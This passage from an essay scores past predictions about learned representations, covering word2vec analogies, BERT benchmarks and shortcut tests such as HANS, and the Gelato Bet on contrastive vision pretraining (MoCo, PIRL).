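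The vectors may have encoded the relations despite these failures. Rogers and colleagues recovered many more of them with a classifier that learned from several examples of each relation. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) measured consistent direction separately from closeness and found that several standard sets of vectors did have consistent directions for the relations in the harder test, though less consistent than the analogy scores had suggested.

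### Why test scores did not carry over to real tasks

Mikolov and colleagues said in 2013 that they believed word vectors that were more accurate on analogies would also be more useful in some applications. *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) compared six kinds of word vector, each with 50 numbers per word, on both downstream tasks and intrinsic tests, which examine the vectors directly.

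A version of word2vec got 52.2% on one analogy test, and an older method by Collobert and Weston got 10.9%. When Schnabel and colleagues used the vectors to help a program find noun phrases, the older method scored slightly higher, 94.12 against 93.93 out of 100. The program scored 93.90 with vectors made by random projection, which came last on 13 of 14 intrinsic tests, and 93.78 without any word vectors.

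They also sorted 50,000 film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Word2vec scored highest of the six, at 75.78, but a classifier that counted the words in each review scored 88.90. A film website that chose the leading vectors in 2015 could therefore have ended up with a worse classifier than word counts would have given it. The comparison does not show what longer vectors could do inside a larger network, because averaging short vectors over a whole review discards a lot of information.

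Chiu and colleagues studied word similarity tests, in which researchers check whether the vectors rank pairs of words in the same order as people do. They trained word2vec on 3.8 billion words with nine window sizes, from one word on each side to thirty. They then ranked the nine sets of vectors by their scores on eight similarity tests and three downstream tasks: labelling parts of speech, dividing sentences into phrases, and finding names. The table gives the correlation between the rankings for four of the tests, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

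| Similarity test | Phrases | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |

Scores on six of the eight similarity tests correlated negatively with performance on all three tasks, so picking vectors at random would have worked better than picking them by any of those six tests. Chiu and colleagues suggest that wide context windows capture a word's topic, while narrow ones capture its grammatical function. Most similarity tests give higher scores to vectors that place related words such as "film" and "cinema" close together, but the three tasks depend on grammatical function. SimLex-999 distinguishes similar words from merely related ones, which may be why it predicted task performance so well.

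The correlations make the differences in accuracy look larger than they are. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 96.9% with the narrowest window to 95.3% with the widest. All three tasks also rely on the same kind of information, and tasks that depend on topic might have favoured wider windows. A better intrinsic test was also possible. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) compared vectors with features from hand-built dictionaries and reported that the resulting scores correlated strongly with downstream results.

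### Did thought vectors bring common sense by May 2025?

The less ambitious parts of Hinton's prediction came true. By May 2025 people could hold a natural conversation with a chatbot, ask it to work through a logic puzzle and flirt with it. These abilities arrived well within the ten-year deadline, but if "on the brink" meant within two or three years, that part was wrong, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022.

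Common sense is harder to judge. Written tests of it typically describe an everyday scene and have the test-taker choose which of several continuations makes sense. By 2025, leading language models answered most questions on the standard tests correctly. On a lenient reading, which requires only sensible answers to everyday questions in text, Hinton was right about the outcome.

There are serious objections to accepting such tests as proof. The questions and close variants may be in a model's training data, and wrong answers may contain clues that they are wrong. High scores can mislead, as on the analogy test, where programs did well on plurals while ignoring most of the question. Common sense also includes much that people rarely write down. In discussing word vectors, Rogers and colleagues note that text leaves out events too commonplace to mention.

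But people judge one another's common sense largely by what they say and do. If a machine handles unfamiliar questions sensibly over long conversations, a sceptic needs to name another task that it should fail. Hinton named no test that could settle the matter. On a strict reading, his prediction requires judgement as dependable as a person's in unfamiliar physical and social situations, and whether it has come true is still disputed. LeCun, for example, still cites common sense as an advantage of world models.

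Attribution depends on how broadly one defines the method. Hinton told an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh that he had been promoting the representation of words as vectors of neural activity since the early 1980s. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe an approach to AI that treats "learning representations from data as the essence of intelligence". Large language models clearly belong to this tradition, because they first look up a learned vector for each word or part of a word, and they learn by predicting text.

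GPT-style models keep a separate vector for every position in the text and repeatedly update each one using others, rather than reducing a sentence to one vector and then reasoning with such vectors. No single vector has to contain the whole thought, and the vector for "bank" changes with the sentence, unlike word2vec's. Much of the behaviour of today's chatbots also comes from post-training.

The fairest mark for attribution is "partial". Hinton correctly predicted that learned vectors would be the basis of conversational machines when this was far from obvious. But those machines did not come from the specific method he predicted, and almost any successful neural network would have satisfied the broad version of his prediction.

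### The early signals in May 2015

The criticisms by Linzen, Chiu and colleagues, and Rogers and colleagues came too late to count as early signals, and so did Schnabel and colleagues' comparison, from September 2015. On the day of Hinton's prediction, the record for word vectors looked like this:

| Early signal | Mark | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark the authors chose | Present | 53.3% on Mikolov and colleagues' own analogy test, against 24.6% for the best earlier vectors in their comparison |
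| Gain on tasks not used in development | Present | On a missing-word test, word2vec alone got 48.0%, below the record of 55.4%, but combining it with other models raised the record to 58.9% |
| Fewer labelled examples needed | Not tested | Neither of the 2013 papers measured how many labels the vectors could save |
| Steady improvement with scale | Present | Accuracy on analogies rose from 13.4% to 50.4% with vectors 12 times as long and about 33 times as much text |
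| New tasks done without further training | Absent | Arithmetic solved word puzzles, but the vectors could not follow an instruction |
| Performance on tests built to defeat shortcuts | Not tested | Linzen published the nearest-neighbour comparison in 2016 |
| Enthusiasm and money | Present | Levy and Goldberg described word2vec as "highly popular, but not well understood" |

The gains from scale already had visible limits. With vectors of 100 numbers, doubling the text from 391 million to 783 million words lowered accuracy from 33.4% to 32.2%. Longer vectors continued to improve, but only on analogies, and nobody had shown that higher accuracy on analogies led to better reasoning.

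The applications of the time also suggested that word embeddings were a useful component rather than a general machine. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (April 2015) lists finding names, analysing grammar, judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases. Each was a separate task with its own system. For whole sentences, the best evidence came from work such as translation and question answering, where LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) saw "extremely promising results" in a review for *Nature*. They expected neural networks to keep improving because the networks needed little hand engineering and could use more data. That forecast did not depend on thought vectors.

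## Scoring the predictions made for BERT

Before Google released BERT in October 2018, Ruder correctly predicted that pretrained language models would replace word embeddings within a year. In 2019, scores on the main benchmark passed a human baseline, which seemed to support the stronger claim that such models understood language almost as well as people do. But tests published that year showed that BERT often used shortcuts to reach its answers.

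### How BERT fills a gap

Devlin and colleagues explain masked-word prediction with the sentence "my dog is hairy". Suppose the program replaces the fourth word with a blank. BERT uses its last layer's vector for that position to score each of the 30,000 words and word pieces in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "hairy" gets probability *p*, the error is −log *p*. If training raises *p* from 0.02 to 0.2, the error falls from 3.9 to 1.6.

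The words "my dog is" don't narrow down the next word much. In "my dog is ___ and sheds on the sofa", the best clue comes after the gap, where a model that reads from left to right can't use it. But a network that reads in both directions can't be trained to predict every word in turn, because information about each word would leak through the other positions into its own prediction. Hiding the word prevents this, with the drawback that BERT learns from only 15% of the words on each pass.

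Devlin and colleagues measured the benefit of BERT's two-way reading by training a left-to-right version on the same text. It judged whether one sentence follows from another with 82.1% accuracy, slightly below the 83.9% of a comparable two-way version. But it scored 77.8 out of 100 at finding the answer to a question in a passage, while the two-way version scored 87.9.

The output layer added in fine-tuning depends on the task. To sort film reviews, the layer converts the vector of a marker at the start of the text into probabilities for "favourable" and "unfavourable". To find names, it classifies the vector of every word. For questions about a passage, it consists of two new vectors, *S* and *E*. If *Tᵢ* is BERT's vector for position *i*, the program returns the stretch of text from *i* to *j* with the highest value of *S*·*Tᵢ* + *E*·*Tⱼ*, where *j* does not come before *i*. Each task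 has its own fine-tuned copy of BERT.

### ELMo, ULMFiT and the first GPT

Three other pretrained language models appeared earlier in 2018. ELMo combined one model that read forwards with another that read backwards, and supplied their vectors as extra inputs to a separate network for each task. ULMFiT, by Howard and Ruder, fine-tuned the whole pretrained model, as BERT later did, but used an older type of network that reads one word at a time. OpenAI's first GPT used the same type of network as BERT, the Transformer, but read only from left to right. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT model the same size as GPT to compare the two.

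Howard and Ruder's best-known result is that, on film reviews, their model matched training from scratch with one-hundredth of the labelled examples, using only 100. This required first training the model to predict words in 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Without that step, 100 labelled examples matched training from scratch on 10 times as many. For sorting news articles by topic, the ratio was 50 with unlabelled articles and 20 without. ELMo also reduced the need for labelled data. According to *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), a system for working out who did what to whom performed as well on 1% of its training data with ELMo as on 10% without it.

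### The modest predictions

Ruder published his essay in July 2018, three months before BERT. It compares the new language models to vision models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most vision projects started from these pretrained models. Ruder wrote that the language models "may have the same wide-ranging impact" on their field. This has come true, but the prediction earns little credit because he wrote "may" and gave no date.

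The forecast he put a date on, that word embeddings would "very likely" be replaced, soon began to come true. In *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP* (2018), Ruder called the use of pretrained language models "probably the most significant NLP trend this year". Nangia and Bowman (2019) reported in *Human vs. Muppet* that by 24 May 2019 the best system on the GLUE benchmark was a variant of BERT, with the original BERT close behind.

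The forecast was therefore right on both outcome and attribution, at least for researchers. There is less evidence about programmers in ordinary companies, because their choices don't appear on leaderboards. If "very likely" means 90%, the forecast's squared error is 0.01. Ruder also showed some foresight, since word embeddings had been the standard choice for five years, but three successful replacements already existed when he wrote.

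In his essay, he also thought a single model was poorly equipped for some tasks, such as following the characters in a story, which requires working out whom each pronoun refers to. Later models did very well on a test of that skill.

Howard and Ruder went further, writing that their method could be applied to "any task in NLP" (natural language processing). They had tested it only on classification, and their conclusion suggested that question answering might need new ways to pretrain and fine-tune. Nine months later, BERT handled question answering with one extra layer, so Howard and Ruder were roughly right about what pretrained models would do but wrong about which method would do it. Even BERT was badly suited to tasks that require writing new text, such as translation.

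### The claim of near-human understanding

Devlin and colleagues did not promise human-level understanding, but some of BERT's scores were close to human scores. On SWAG, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, BERT got 86.3% right and a human expert got 85.0%. The expert's score was based on only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about seven points either way. A group of five people got 88.0%.

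Nangia and Bowman wrote in 2019 that BERT's performance on GLUE seemed "genuinely close to human performance". They were describing results on a benchmark, and their paper is full of caveats. The stronger claim, that BERT understood written English almost as well as people do, has to be inferred from how such scores looked to readers. If that claim were true, BERT should also have come close to people on new tests that people find easy.

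The main evidence was the benchmark introduced in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which combined nine existing tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. A system's score is its average over the nine tasks. After systems caught up with human performance, many of the same researchers introduced a harder set of tasks in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

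| Benchmark | Date | System | Score | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | Best system at launch | 70.0 | None yet |
| GLUE | June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | None yet |
| GLUE | October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | None yet |
| GLUE | May 2019 | A variant of BERT | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| GLUE | July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | BERT | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | BERT with training on related tasks | 71.5 | 89.8 |
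| SuperGLUE | January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.3 | 89.8 |

Machines passed the human estimate on GLUE less than two months after Nangia and Bowman published it and nine months after BERT appeared. The estimate was deliberately conservative. Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority answer of five people. BERT beat the human annotators at recognising duplicate questions, but it had trained on 364,000 examples whose labels followed rules that Nangia and Bowman found hard to state. On the questions where all five people agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT scored 83.5.

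BERT also needed far more examples to learn a task than people did, though far fewer than a network without pretraining would have. When Nangia and Bowman limited it to 500 examples per task, its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 86.7% to 61.8%. People scored 92.0% after 20 examples.

BERT's score fell from 80.5 on GLUE to 69.0 on SuperGLUE partly because of how Wang and colleagues chose the SuperGLUE tasks. They ran BERT on the candidates and discarded those that were too easy for it. Any model would score lower on a benchmark built this way.

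The forecasts in the SuperGLUE paper turned out to be too cautious. SuperGLUE expected the gaps between BERT and people to be "challenging to close", and significant progress to require substantial innovations in several areas of machine learning. About 20 months later, DeBERTa, a Microsoft model similar in design to BERT, passed the benchmark's estimate of human performance. "Challenging" is too vague to mark wrong, but readers who took it to mean many years were misled.

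*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that SuperGLUE's estimates of human performance are unreliable, partly because some rest on only 100 examples. A half-point lead over such an estimate is not evidence that a machine understands language better than people do.

### Three tests for shortcuts

The benchmark scores did not show how BERT was getting its answers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were using three shortcuts, so they built a test called HANS from program-generated sentences on which these shortcuts fail.

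| Shortcut: say that the second sentence follows if ... | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| it is a complete grammatical unit within the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

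McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older models on MNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE. All four scored well on MNLI's standard test and nearly always answered correctly on HANS when the shortcut gave the right answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did better than the others on some kinds of sentence, but got 0% when the subject and object had changed places.

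The training data encouraged this behaviour. In MNLI, the first shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 training examples and the wrong one for 261. A standard test drawn from the same source has the same imbalance, so a model can score well on it by using the shortcut. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well on sentences from elsewhere.

Despite this failure, BERT had apparently learned some of the necessary grammar in pretraining. McCoy and colleagues point out that other work had found it could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also reduced the errors, which suggests that the original fine-tuning had done little to make BERT use what it had learned.

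*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a second test, in which a model is given a reason and a claim and must pick the unstated assumption that connects them. For "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella", the right choice is "It is bad to get wet" and the wrong one might be "It is good to get wet". BERT's best run got 77% right, compared with about 80% for untrained people.

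Niven and Kao then removed the reason and the claim, so that BERT saw only the two assumptions. The task no longer made sense, but BERT's best run still got 71%. Some words were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and choosing the one with "not" was right 61% of the time.

Niven and Kao removed these clues by adding a copy of each question with the claim reversed, which also swapped the right and wrong answers. A word that appeared with the right answer in the original appeared with the wrong one in the copy. BERT's best result fell to 53%, and its average was 50%. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

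BERT's 77% score on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task was no longer evidence of comprehension once "Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" showed that the model could get it from statistical clues in the dataset. But this result doesn't justify the same conclusion about BERT's pretraining method. The task had only 1,210 training examples, in which the clues were easier to learn than the arguments, and BERT failed to train properly in 5 of 20 runs.

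In the third study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested whether two models with the same score had learned the same thing. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, all from the same pretrained weights, and varied only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|
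| Standard MNLI test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 5% | 55% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |

The standard scores of these copies were almost no help in predicting which ones could tell "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of the same copies, describes two groups, one that used grammar fairly successfully and another that largely ignored word order.

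The variation between fine-tuned copies also weakens claims about what BERT can't do. The 0% in the first HANS paper was partly bad luck, since another copy might have scored 40% or 60%. A single fine-tuned model is a poor basis for judging a pretraining method, although even the best copy was far less reliable than people on these sentences.

### Later models and the danger of underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, who helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE, thought the field had overreacted to such findings. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he warned that researchers were citing the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. He randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The typical delay between a model's release and its analysis was nearly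 three years.

Models could improve a lot during such a delay. One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 test that adds misleading sentences to passages in a reading-comprehension benchmark. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Year | Ordinary passages | With misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT (smaller version) | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet (smaller version) | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

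In SuperGLUE's Winograd test, the machine has to work out who or what a pronoun refers to. BERT scored slightly below chance, and DeBERTa scored 96%. Ruder had thought a single language model was poorly equipped for this kind of task.

These results count against the view that BERT's failures showed a permanent limit of pretraining, but they don't show that models had stopped relying on shortcuts. The misleading sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, and a model that resolves pronouns well may still do poorly on HANS. Bowman objected to claims about current models that weren't based on tests of those models, and this objection applies to optimistic claims as well.

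He also objected to reading too much into tests that consist only of questions some model got wrong. That model would score zero by construction, and a careful person might too if people reasonably disagree about the answers. HANS doesn't have this problem, because its questions come from fixed templates and have clear answers.

The claim that BERT itself had near-human understanding was wrong. The optimists were right about the broader claim that pretraining on raw text would lead to machines that handle most everyday written language well, but the chatbots that now do this developed from GPT's next-word prediction, not BERT's masked-word prediction.

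BERT-style models remain in wide use in 2025 and 2026, mostly for narrow, high-volume tasks. They sort and filter text, pick out names, and turn documents into vectors that search engines can match to queries. Many chatbots rely on such models to find relevant documents before answering. BERT-style models are much smaller than chatbots and produce a label or a vector in one pass, so they can process millions of pages with relatively little compute. This range of uses is level-one generality, much as Devlin and colleagues described it in 2018.

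### The early signals in 2018

Ruder and others already knew about shortcuts before BERT appeared. His July essay cites a finding that a model could get about 67% of the answers right on a popular inference test without reading the first sentence of each pair. HANS, the argument study and the 100 copies all came later, so they don't count here. At the end of 2018 the signals for BERT were as follows:

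| Early signal | Mark | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark the authors chose | Present | 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for GPT |
| Gain on tasks not used in development | Present | 86.3% on SWAG, which played no part in the published comparisons of BERT's design, against 78.0% for GPT |
| Fewer labelled examples needed | Present | Tenfold savings for the related models ELMo and ULMFiT; for BERT, 70.1% on an inference task with 2,500 examples, against 56.0% for GPT |
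| Steady improvement with scale | Present | Accuracy on MNLI rose at each step from 77.9% with the smallest of six models to 86.6% with the largest |
| New tasks done without further training | Absent | Every task required a separately fine-tuned copy |
| Performance on tests built to defeat shortcuts | Absent | On WNLI, GLUE's version of the Winograd test, Devlin and colleagues submitted the commoner answer every time, because no trained system had beaten that |
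| Enthusiasm and money | Present | Ruder's review of the year, and a best-paper award for ELMo at a leading conference |

The clearest difference from word2vec in 2015 is the evidence on labelled examples, which directly supported the level-one forecast. However, BERT needed a new copy for each task, which was equally direct evidence against expecting it to reach level two.

The result on WNLI was harder to interpret. The task had only 634 training examples, and some of its development questions repeated training sentences with the opposite answer, so a model that memorised its training data could do worse than chance. Wang and colleagues reported that by July 2019 researchers had raised the best score from 65.1% to 90.4%, largely by generating more training examples. The failure in 2018 therefore did not prove that pretrained models could not resolve pronouns.

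## Scoring the predictions made for contrastive vision learning

In September 2014 Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, bet his colleague Jitendra Malik that within a year machines would learn to find objects in photographs without ImageNet's human labels. He lost, but around the end of 2019 contrastive learning produced the result he had predicted. A broader prediction, that learning from unlabelled data would bring machines closer to human intelligence, has no deadline and is harder to score.

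### The Gelato Bet

The bet concerned R-CNN, a program that draws a box around each object it finds. Its makers pretrained a network on ImageNet's labelled photographs, then fine-tuned it on Pascal VOC, a smaller collection with boxes around 20 kinds of object. *Rich Feature Hierarchies* (2014) reported a score of 54% on the 2010 edition of Pascal, compared with 33% for an earlier system with hand-designed features. Efros (2023), in *“The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!” (almost) 10 Years Later*, recalls being surprised that ImageNet helped, because its categories were so different from Pascal's. He wondered whether the improvement came from the labels or just from the extra pictures.

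Malik promised to buy Efros a gelato if, by 23 September 2015, some method matched or beat R-CNN on Pascal detection without any extra human annotations in pretraining. This bet is far easier to score than Hinton's forecast about common sense because it set a deadline, ruled out a specific kind of pretraining data and required a specific score on a test that other laboratories already ran.

In one attempt, Efros and two co-authors cut two neighbouring patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. Hays explains in *“Unsupervised” Self Supervised Deep Learning*, a 2026 university lecture, that the network could use a shortcut. Lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, and the resulting colour fringes reveal where in the photograph a patch came from. On the 2007 edition of Pascal, pretraining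 on the patch task raised the detector's score from 40.7 to 46.3, while pretraining with ImageNet labels raised it to 54.2.

The terms of the bet did not say which network a challenger could use. If 54.2 was a fixed target and any network was allowed, Efros missed by only a few months, because the same pretraining with a larger network, VGG-16, soon scored 61.7. The larger network alone does not explain that score, since VGG-16 without pretraining scored 42.4. But VGG-16 pretrained with ImageNet labels scored 68.6, and Efros's question was whether labels add anything. Answering it requires comparing the same network pretrained with and without labels. On that reading, pretraining without labels did eventually match pretraining with them, but about four years later than Efros predicted.

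### Would the trend have given the right year?

The table tracks the gap on the 2007 edition of Pascal separately for each type of network. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

| Network | Year | Pretraining without labels | Score | Score with ImageNet labels | Gap |
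|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2015 | Positions of patches | 51.1 | 56.8 | 5.7 |
| AlexNet | 2018 | Jigsaw puzzles with foreign pieces | 56.5 | 59.1 | 2.6 |
| AlexNet | 2018 | DeepCluster | 55.4 | 56.8 | 1.4 |
| VGG-16 | 2015 | Positions of patches | 61.7 | 68.6 | 6.9 |
| VGG-16 | 2017 | Objects tracked through videos | 63.2 | 67.3 | 4.1 |
| VGG-16 | 2018 | DeepCluster | 65.9 | 67.3 | 1.4 |
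| VGG-16 | 2019 | DeeperCluster | 67.8 | 70.3 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 2017 | Several tasks combined | 70.5 | 74.2 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 2019 | Local aggregation | 69.1 | 74.6 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 2019 | MoCo | 74.9 | 74.4 | −0.5 |

Some of the change in the gap between label-free and supervised networks comes from the supervised baseline. Noroozi, Vinjimoor and colleagues noticed in *Boosting Self-Supervised Learning via Knowledge Transfer* that researchers often fine-tuned their label-free networks under different settings from the supervised ones. With the same settings, supervised AlexNet scored 59.1. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), which introduced DeepCluster, used the older figure of 56.8. Against 59.1, DeepCluster on AlexNet would have trailed by 3.7 points instead of 1.4.

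*Transitive Invariance for Self-supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Wang, He and Gupta, 2017) reported the VGG-16 result for 2017. A straight line from the 2015 gap to the gap in that paper falls by 1.4 points a year and reaches zero around 2020. A line from 2015 to DeepCluster's VGG-16 result reaches zero in 2019. A line through the AlexNet results of 2015 and of Noroozi and colleagues gives 2020 or 2021, as does a line ending at the VGG-16 result for 2019. MoCo came out in November 2019, so any of these lines would have been much closer than Efros's guess of one year.

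There was some luck in this. The trend was useless on ResNets, the type of network on which unlabelled pretraining overtook labelled pretraining. *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning* (Doersch and Zisserman, 2017) nearly matched labelled pretraining with a ResNet-101, but two years later the gap was larger for local aggregation on a ResNet-50. MoCo then moved the result from 5.5 points behind labelled pretraining to half a point ahead in one step, using the same 1.28 million pictures. No one could have drawn a trend line in September 2014 either, because there were no earlier results.

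Specialists close to the work were too cautious. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) mentioned the gelato bet and wrote that the hope behind it "remains unfulfilled". They saw "still a long way to go before definitively surpassing supervised pre-training", although their best network scored 69.2 on Pascal detection, against 70.5 for one pre-trained with labels. MoCo surpassed supervised pre-training on Pascal detection about six months later. The word "definitively" makes their claim partly defensible, because their networks were much further behind at classifying images.

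### How contrastive learning works

In most of the earlier methods, a network had to predict something about a picture, such as how a program had shuffled its pieces. In contrastive learning it has to recognise the same picture in two disguises. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained MoCo this way:

1. A program makes two versions of a photograph by cropping it at random, shifting its colours, and sometimes flipping it or turning it grey.
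2. A network turns each version into a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. The first vector is the query and the second is its matching key.
3. The program compares the query with the matching key and with keys from many other photographs.
4. It adjusts the weights to pull the query towards its matching key and push it away from the others.

If one crop shows a dog's head and the other its back legs, the network can match them only by giving similar vectors to things that belong together. The colour changes stop it from relying on colour alone.

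The error that training reduces is called InfoNCE:

*L* = −log[exp(*q*·*k₊*/τ) / Σ exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/τ)], with the sum running from *i* = 0 to *K*

- *q* is the query and *k₊* is its matching key.
- *kᵢ* runs over all the keys, namely the matching one and *K* keys from other photographs.
- The dot product *q*·*k* is the cosine similarity, because the vectors have length 1.
- τ, the temperature, sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. A lower τ magnifies them.

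Suppose there are two other photographs, τ is 0.2, and the query's similarity is 0.8 to its match and 0.4 and 0.1 to the others. Dividing by τ gives 4, 2 and 0.5, and the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.6. The network gives the match a probability of 54.6/63.6 = 0.86, so the error is −log 0.86 = 0.15. If training raises the similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the 0.4 to 0.2, the probability rises to 0.95 and the error falls to 0.05. Word2vec's negative sampling is similar, except that it classifies each pair separately as real or random, while here the network picks one key from several.

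Comparing each photograph with more candidates makes the task harder and the vectors more useful. A machine with eight processors could handle only 1,024 photographs at a time, so Kaiming He and colleagues kept a queue of 65,536 candidate vectors, called keys, from recent batches. To keep the keys comparable as the network changed, they used a slowly changing second copy of the network to make them. At each step, each weight in the copy was set to 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the main network's value. When the old value's share was reduced to 90%, accuracy on a linear probe fell from 59.0% to 55.2%, and at 0% training failed.

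*Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (Misra and van der Maaten, 2019) applied the idea to jigsaw puzzles. A network trained to identify how a picture's pieces were shuffled must encode their order in its vector, although that order is unrelated to what the picture shows. The paper's method, PIRL, instead trains the network to give the shuffled picture the same vector as the original. With the same type of network and the same photographs, accuracy on an ImageNet linear probe rose from 45.7% to 63.6%.

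SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google introduced in February 2020, used very large batches instead of MoCo's queue. It also altered the images more strongly and added a small network before the comparison. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes a second version of MoCo that adopted similar changes, including SimCLR's blurring of images. This version's linear-probe accuracy was 71.1%, up from 60.6% for the first.

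Contrastive pretraining beat labelled pretraining, but only on some measures. MoCo scored higher on seven detection and segmentation tasks and at least 0.8 points lower at labelling every pixel in Pascal's pictures. In Misra and van der Maaten's main detection test, PIRL scored higher on the stricter measures, with 59.7 against 57.4 when boxes had to overlap by 75%. On the 50% measure in the table above, it scored 80.7 against 81.1, so a judge with only PIRL's results would have ruled against Efros even in December 2019.

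### Linear probes pointed the wrong way

On ImageNet linear probes, labelled pretraining was still far ahead. Misra and van der Maaten list 75.9% for a network trained with labels, 63.6% for PIRL and 60.6% for MoCo. Anyone who followed only these scores would have thought contrastive pretraining was years from overtaking labelled pretraining, when it had just done so on object detection. The comparison also favours the supervised network, which had already trained on the labels that the probe tests.

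Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, checked whether probes predict how well a network does after fine-tuning. They generated pictures of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and aeroplanes, so that they could have as many labels as they wanted. They then compared four kinds of pretraining, two of them contrastive, on classifying objects, judging their orientation, outlining them and estimating depth. Their measure of usefulness was the saving in labels:

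*U*(*n*) = *n̂*/*n* − 1

Here *n* is the number of labelled pictures used in fine-tuning, and *n̂* is the number that a network without pretraining needs to reach the same accuracy. If 1,000 labels with pretraining give the same accuracy as 3,000 without it, *U* is 2.

Linear-probe scores did not correlate with performance after fine-tuning, and the ranking of methods changed from task to task. Pretraining also tended to help less as labels became plentiful. Most often, the network without pretraining caught up before its own accuracy levelled off. The test images showed objects floating in empty space and were much simpler than photographs, so the effects may differ in size on photographs.

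Efros has since called ImageNet probing a "big mistake". He points out that a linear probe mapping 2,000 features to 1,000 categories has two million weights of its own, so the probe itself can learn a lot from the labels. Linear probing is still a fair test for people who intend to use a frozen network with a linear classifier, but it poorly predicted the performance of the fine-tuned detectors in the Gelato Bet.

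### Pictures that people had already sorted

Pretraining on ImageNet without its labels still benefits from human work that is missing when a machine learns from whatever a camera records. People chose the pictures, which mostly show one object in clear view, and made the categories roughly equal in size.

*Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019) measured how much accuracy DeepCluster, which groups similar pictures and trains a network to predict the group, lost when it was trained on uncurated pictures. A linear probe on ImageNet got 48.4% right after pretraining on ImageNet's pictures, but 34.1% after pretraining on 1.3 million random Flickr photographs. An improved method, DeeperCluster, recovered most of the difference, reaching 45.6%, but used 96 million photographs.

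PIRL lost less when a million random Flickr photographs replaced ImageNet in its training. Its accuracy on the ImageNet probe fell from 63.6% to 57.8%, but its accuracy at recognising places rose from 49.8% to 51.0%. Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern when pretraining with jigsaw puzzles. Their 14 million ImageNet pictures worked as well as 100 million from Flickr for Pascal's objects, but only as well as one million from Flickr for places. So part of the advantage of curated pictures is that they resemble the pictures in the test.

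Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021), in *Divide and Contrast*, found that contrastive learning also performed worse on less curated collections. They suspected that most photographs in a random collection have nothing in common with the query, so the network can reject them without learning fine distinctions. They sorted the collection into clusters of similar pictures and trained on each cluster separately, which recovered much of the lost performance.

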